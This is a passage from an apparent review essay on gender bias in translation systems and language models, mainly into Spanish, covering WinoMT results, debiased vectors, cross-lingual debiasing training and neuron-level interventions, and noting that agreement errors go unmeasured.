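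The gain in gender accuracy also depends on whether the sentence uses *her* or *Mary*. The system without ready-made vectors was almost perfect after *her*, so there was little bias to remove. After *Mary*, it chose the correct gender 69.5 per cent of the time, and hard debiasing on both sides raised that to 100 per cent.

The 12 per cent score for hard-debiased Spanish vectors probably reflects the design of the test rather than the damage that earlier sections would predict. The system with hard-debiased vectors on both sides used the same Spanish vectors and scored 99.9 per cent, while ordinary GloVe on the English side alone scored 2.6. All the test sentences share one pattern, so a system gets nearly all of them right or nearly all of them wrong depending on whether it happens to learn that pattern. The scores also conflict with the printed examples. The system with hard-debiased English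 vectors scored 100 per cent after *her*, yet one of its sample translations after *her* contains the masculine *amigo*.

The translation of the occupation would have been a better measure. For a female refrigeration mechanic, most systems wrote *mi amiga trabaja como mecánico*, with a feminine friend and a masculine job title. Only the system with GN-GloVe on both sides wrote *mecánica*, and only that system wrote *operadora* for a woman who operates a mine shuttle car. Escudé Font and Costa-jussà report that it was better at such job titles in general, but they give examples and no percentage.

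The translator also kept adjusting the supplied vectors during training, so the debiased values were only a starting point. The experiment is good evidence that a translator can start from debiased vectors without losing much quality, but weak evidence that doing so makes its translations fairer.

### Translation from English in 2025 and 2026

Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer (2019) introduced the test now known as WinoMT in *Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation*. It uses sentences such as "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the operation", where *her* shows that the doctor is a woman. The four commercial and two academic systems tested made gender-biased errors in all eight target languages.

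Replacing dedicated translation systems with large language models did not remove gender bias by itself. Sant, Escolano and colleagues (2024) found more bias in base language models than in dedicated systems when translating into Spanish and Catalan. *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (2026) reports that language models still do not generally outperform dedicated systems on WinoMT. Both are more accurate for men than for women, and more accurate when the person's gender fits the stereotype.

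WinoMT scores cover sentences in which the English specifies the gender. The translations that Rescigno and colleagues annotated word by word allow a comparison with sentences that leave it open. These translations are in Italian, which requires much the same gender choices as Spanish. TowerInstruct is a language model for translation, and mBART is an older system. The table counts people whose gender was visible in the Italian.

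| Person in the English | Gender in the Italian | TowerInstruct | mBART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | Feminine | 104 | 88 |
| Woman | Masculine | 8 | 25 |
| Man | Masculine | 173 | 165 |
| Man | Feminine | 0 | 2 |
| Left open | Masculine | 215 | 221 |
| Left open | Feminine | 35 | 29 |

TowerInstruct translated a woman as a man in 7 per cent of these cases and mBART in 22 per cent, so the newer model uses the context much better. But it was barely better when the context gave no clue to the person's gender: TowerInstruct chose the masculine 86 per cent of the time and mBART 88 per cent.

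*GENDEROUS* (Hackenbuchner, Gkovedarou and Daems, 2025) measured the same default in Spanish, using 480 English sentences with no clue to gender, such as *the clever assistant finished the work*. Of the 30 occupations in the sentences, ten are held mostly by women, ten mostly by men and ten by both. In early 2025, DeepL, Google Translate, GPT-4o and the smaller EuroLLM gave a masculine translation in 73.5 per cent of cases on average, and GPT-4o in 80 per cent. A system that only followed stereotypes, and split the balanced occupations evenly, would have given a masculine translation in about 50 per cent of cases.

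Across Spanish, German and Greek, translations used masculine forms for mostly male and balanced occupations about nine times in ten. If that rate also holds for Spanish alone, roughly 40 per cent of the sentences about mostly female occupations must have been translated as masculine too. The stereotype therefore affects which occupations are sometimes translated as feminine, while nearly all others default to masculine. Changing *the work* to *their work* produced no neutral translations in Spanish.

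*Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (2025) reports the accuracy of speech translation from English into Spanish. One kind of model scored 80.6 per cent for feminine words and 91.4 per cent for masculine ones, and a second kind scored 39.2 and 76.7 per cent. The paper also compares the second model's output with its training text. The masculine form was more common in that text for 400 of 453 Spanish examples, but the model used the feminine in 116 of them. The feminine was more common for the other 53, but the model used the masculine in 31. Some of those 31 were presumably correct, since the speaker may have been a man. Even so, the model does not simply copy the more frequent form, so the proposal to rebalance the training text would not ensure equal treatment even if it made the two forms equally frequent.

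Missing gender information in the source text can't explain all the errors. German job titles usually show a person's gender, as Spanish ones do, so a translator from German into Spanish seldom has to guess. *Are All Spanish Doctors Male?* (2025) tested five translation systems and GPT-4o-mini from German into Spanish and six other gendered languages. Most were still biased, though GPT-4o-mini did better than the dedicated translation systems.

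### Remedies that act on the translator

Debiasing the translator itself has had uneven effects. *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias* (2025) compares ordinary and debiased versions of OPUS-MT, a family of open translation models, on a sentence about a female mechanic. Debiasing raised the number of feminine translations from 43 to 55 out of 128 in Spanish, and from 72 to all 128 in Ukrainian. When the mechanic's gender was unspecified, the debiased Spanish model still produced only masculine translations. The test used a single sentence, but its results, like the Italian counts, separate the two problems.

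Asking for alternatives has more effect when the source sentence leaves gender open. Hackenbuchner and colleagues asked GPT-4o for every possible gender variant of the translation for 30 of their sentences. It gave an average of 2.6 Spanish versions per sentence. Of these, 43 per cent were masculine, 39 per cent were feminine, and 11 per cent were neutral or showed both forms. The remaining 7 per cent contained errors, a category that includes failed agreement such as *el serio ama de llaves* (the serious housekeeper), where the adjective should be *seria*. With the ordinary prompt, GPT-4o's error rate was at most 6 per cent in any of the four target languages. Balancing the genders therefore reduced correctness little or not at all, although 30 sentences are too few to detect a small reduction. EuroLLM could not follow the instruction and mostly returned incomplete or English text.

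Further training can improve translation when a sentence contains clues to a person's gender. In *Linguistic Knowledge-Infused Fine-Tuning for Mitigating Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, Garcia Estrada, Mash and colleagues (2026) trained two 7-billion-parameter language models to identify the people in a sentence and the clues to their gender before translating. In English-to-Spanish translation, gender accuracy rose by 15 percentage points and the gap between the genders fell by 27.

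Those two numbers imply something useful about who benefited. Suppose that both describe the same model, that the test has equal numbers of women and men, and that men were ahead before and after. If accuracy rises by F points for women and M for men, then

(F + M) / 2 = 15 and F − M = 27

which gives F = 28.5 and M = 1.5. Nearly all the improvement would be for women, at no cost to men. That isn't automatic. *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* describes a trade-off in some of its language models as a redistribution of accuracy rather than a uniform improvement.

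This method trains the model to find and use gender information, whereas hard debiasing deletes it. Using that information is the sounder approach for a sentence containing *her*, because the error comes from ignoring the pronoun. The method helps less with *the assistant finished the work*, which gives no clue to the assistant's gender.

All these figures describe systems older than the best ones of late 2026, which may do better.

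### English training for models that write other languages

Developers usually adjust large language models by training them further, and most of the data for reducing bias is in English. In *Cross-Lingual Transfer of Debiasing and Detoxification in Multilingual LLMs*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández tested how well the effects of such English training transfer to other languages. They examined seven models in 20 languages. Three of the models often answered in the wrong language before any correction, so the team trained the other four: Aya 23, Aya Expanse, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 9B.

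They compared two kinds of training against bias:

- In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to predict acceptable text. The team used 95,000 sentences in which people had changed the gender, race or age of whoever was mentioned, for example from "women like shopping" to "men like shopping". This is an English relative of counterfactual augmentation.
- In direct preference optimisation (DPO), each example has a preferred and a rejected answer, and training makes the first more likely and the second less likely. The team used 1,100 such examples.

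Fine-tuning on the rewritten sentences lowered bias in other languages on all three benchmarks in nearly every case. DPO lowered it on all three only for the Aya models, which were trained on 23 languages. DPO used a far smaller dataset, which may explain its weaker results.

The results for Spanish depend on the test. On CrowS-Pairs, fine-tuning in English transferred poorly to Spanish, although the two languages share an alphabet and much vocabulary, and Spanish has plenty of training text. CrowS-Pairs covers nine kinds of bias, including race and religion, so this result isn't specifically about gender. On a set of multiple-choice questions, DPO reduced gender bias somewhat in Llama 3.1's Spanish answers.

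Similarity to English, whether in grammar, family or geography, did not predict how well debiasing transferred. But the comparison could hardly have detected an effect of grammatical gender, because Chinese is the only one of the eight non-English languages in the CrowS-Pairs test that lacks it.

Whenever bias or toxicity fell in another language, at least one measure of language ability got worse. Fine-tuning sharply reduced the models' ability to answer factual questions and to stay in the language of the prompt, and it made their text less varied. DPO made the Aya models' text less fluent but more varied.

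The team found a similar pattern with toxic language. DPO on 25,000 English examples lowered Llama 3.1's average toxicity score in other languages from 0.54 to 0.34, while fine-tuning on harmless comments raised it to 0.57. But after DPO, Llama 3.1 also switched out of the prompt's language more often. In one example, DPO removed the toxicity from its continuation of a German prompt, but the continuation was no longer in German.

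None of the measures tests grammatical agreement separately. A program identified the language of each answer, but it would accept *la enfermera cansado* as Spanish. The fluency score measures how improbable the text is according to another model, so a wrong ending would affect it slightly. But Neplenbroek and colleagues report the median over many texts, so occasional agreement errors could easily go unnoticed.

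They recommend debiasing in the language people will use. This is sensible given the drawbacks, but training in one gendered language isn't reliably better. For the older mBERT, *Multiple-Debias* (2026) reports that augmentation in a single language gave inconsistent results in German and Spanish, and that some methods combining several languages were more consistent. Spanish output also isn't always more biased than English output. In *SESGO* (2025), three of six models were more biased in Spanish than in English on matched questions that gave too little information to answer.

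### Averages and stereotypes after training

*Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) reports that training after pretraining made language models assign female gender more often across occupations, but the original models' stereotypes persisted. The fine-tuning text contained only 7.7 per cent more female words than male ones, too small a difference to explain the shift.

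The average share of women can rise while the stereotype stays the same. In an invented example, a model describes 20 per cent of engineers and 80 per cent of nurses as women before training, and 35 and 95 per cent afterwards. The average rises from 50 to 65 per cent, but the gap between the jobs is still 60 points. A study that reported only the average would show a large change but not the constant gap.

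### Editing a model's internal activations

Some researchers intervene inside the model while it writes, which is closer to correcting a word vector. In *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models*, You, Nikeghbal and Diesner (2026) looked for individual units in Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 that respond mainly to masculine, feminine or neutral sentences. They asked the models to rewrite a sentence in one of the three forms and switched off the units for the other two. This controlled gender more precisely than two existing methods and produced fewer words of the unwanted genders. Most of the units were in the models' first few layers.

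All the data was English, and part of the evaluation counted words like *he*, *woman* and *person*, a method that misses most gendered words in Spanish. If the units for feminine people also respond to feminine nouns for objects, switching them off could produce errors such as *el llave* instead of *la llave*, though nobody seems to have checked. This is more of a concern because the units are early in the model, and grammatical gender may be stored there too, since it is a property of the noun itself.

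Researchers have applied INLP to language models as well as static vectors. *Compositional Bias Control in Large Language Models* (2025) applies it to the last layer of Llama 3.1, using 39 English pairs such as *father* and *mother* to find the directions to remove. Doing the same with Spanish pairs such as *padre* and *madre* would also remove some information about grammatical agreement, and the model could then generate the wrong article.

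Research on political bias gives some reason for caution. *Bias Beyond Borders* (2026) compares two ways of adding a direction to a model's activations to change its political leaning. One method's performance dropped more sharply in languages with complex word forms. A gender direction might well cause more problems, because gender, unlike political leaning, affects grammatical agreement.

*Dual Debiasing*, by Limisiewicz and colleagues, comes closest to a suitable method. It protects factual gender, such as that of a nurse who is a woman, but this is different from protecting the grammatical gender of a noun like *llave* (key).

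### What carries over from static vectors

Several problems with static vectors also occur in language models. Word pairs mix grammatical agreement with meaning, English tests need redesigning, and general measures of quality miss problems with gender. The translations into Spanish in *Mind the Inclusivity Gap* had an average quality score of 0.95 out of 1, even though the models could not consistently produce gender-neutral wording when it was appropriate.

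Tests for language models can avoid revealing the answer through grammar. *From Language to Country to Valence* (2026) hides both the person and the job in sentences like "____ works as ____ in a technology company". The options are *él* with *ingeniero* and *ella* with *ingeniera*. Both are grammatical, so agreement can't rule one out, but a general preference for the masculine could still affect the model's choice.

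The geometry carries over less well to language models. A language model can use a pronoun ten words earlier to identify a nurse as a woman, but it could still fail to use that pronoun even if the starting vectors of *enfermero* and *enfermera* were made symmetrical, as Shift does. The erratic results of the 2019 translation experiment are consistent with this, since a correction at the input passes through a whole network before it reaches the output.

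A model that writes Spanish needs grammatical gender, so a correction cannot remove it from every word. Users can prompt a language model for both the masculine and feminine translations of *the assistant*, which is not possible with static vectors.

A fairly simple experiment still missing is to debias a model that writes Spanish, by training it or editing its activations, and count three kinds of error before and after: women translated as men, people of unspecified gender given a stereotyped one, and wrong gender agreement with nouns for things. The studies of English training and of neuron editing each leave out at least the agreement errors. No one appears to have used vectors corrected with INLP-Gram or Shift in a translator, either.
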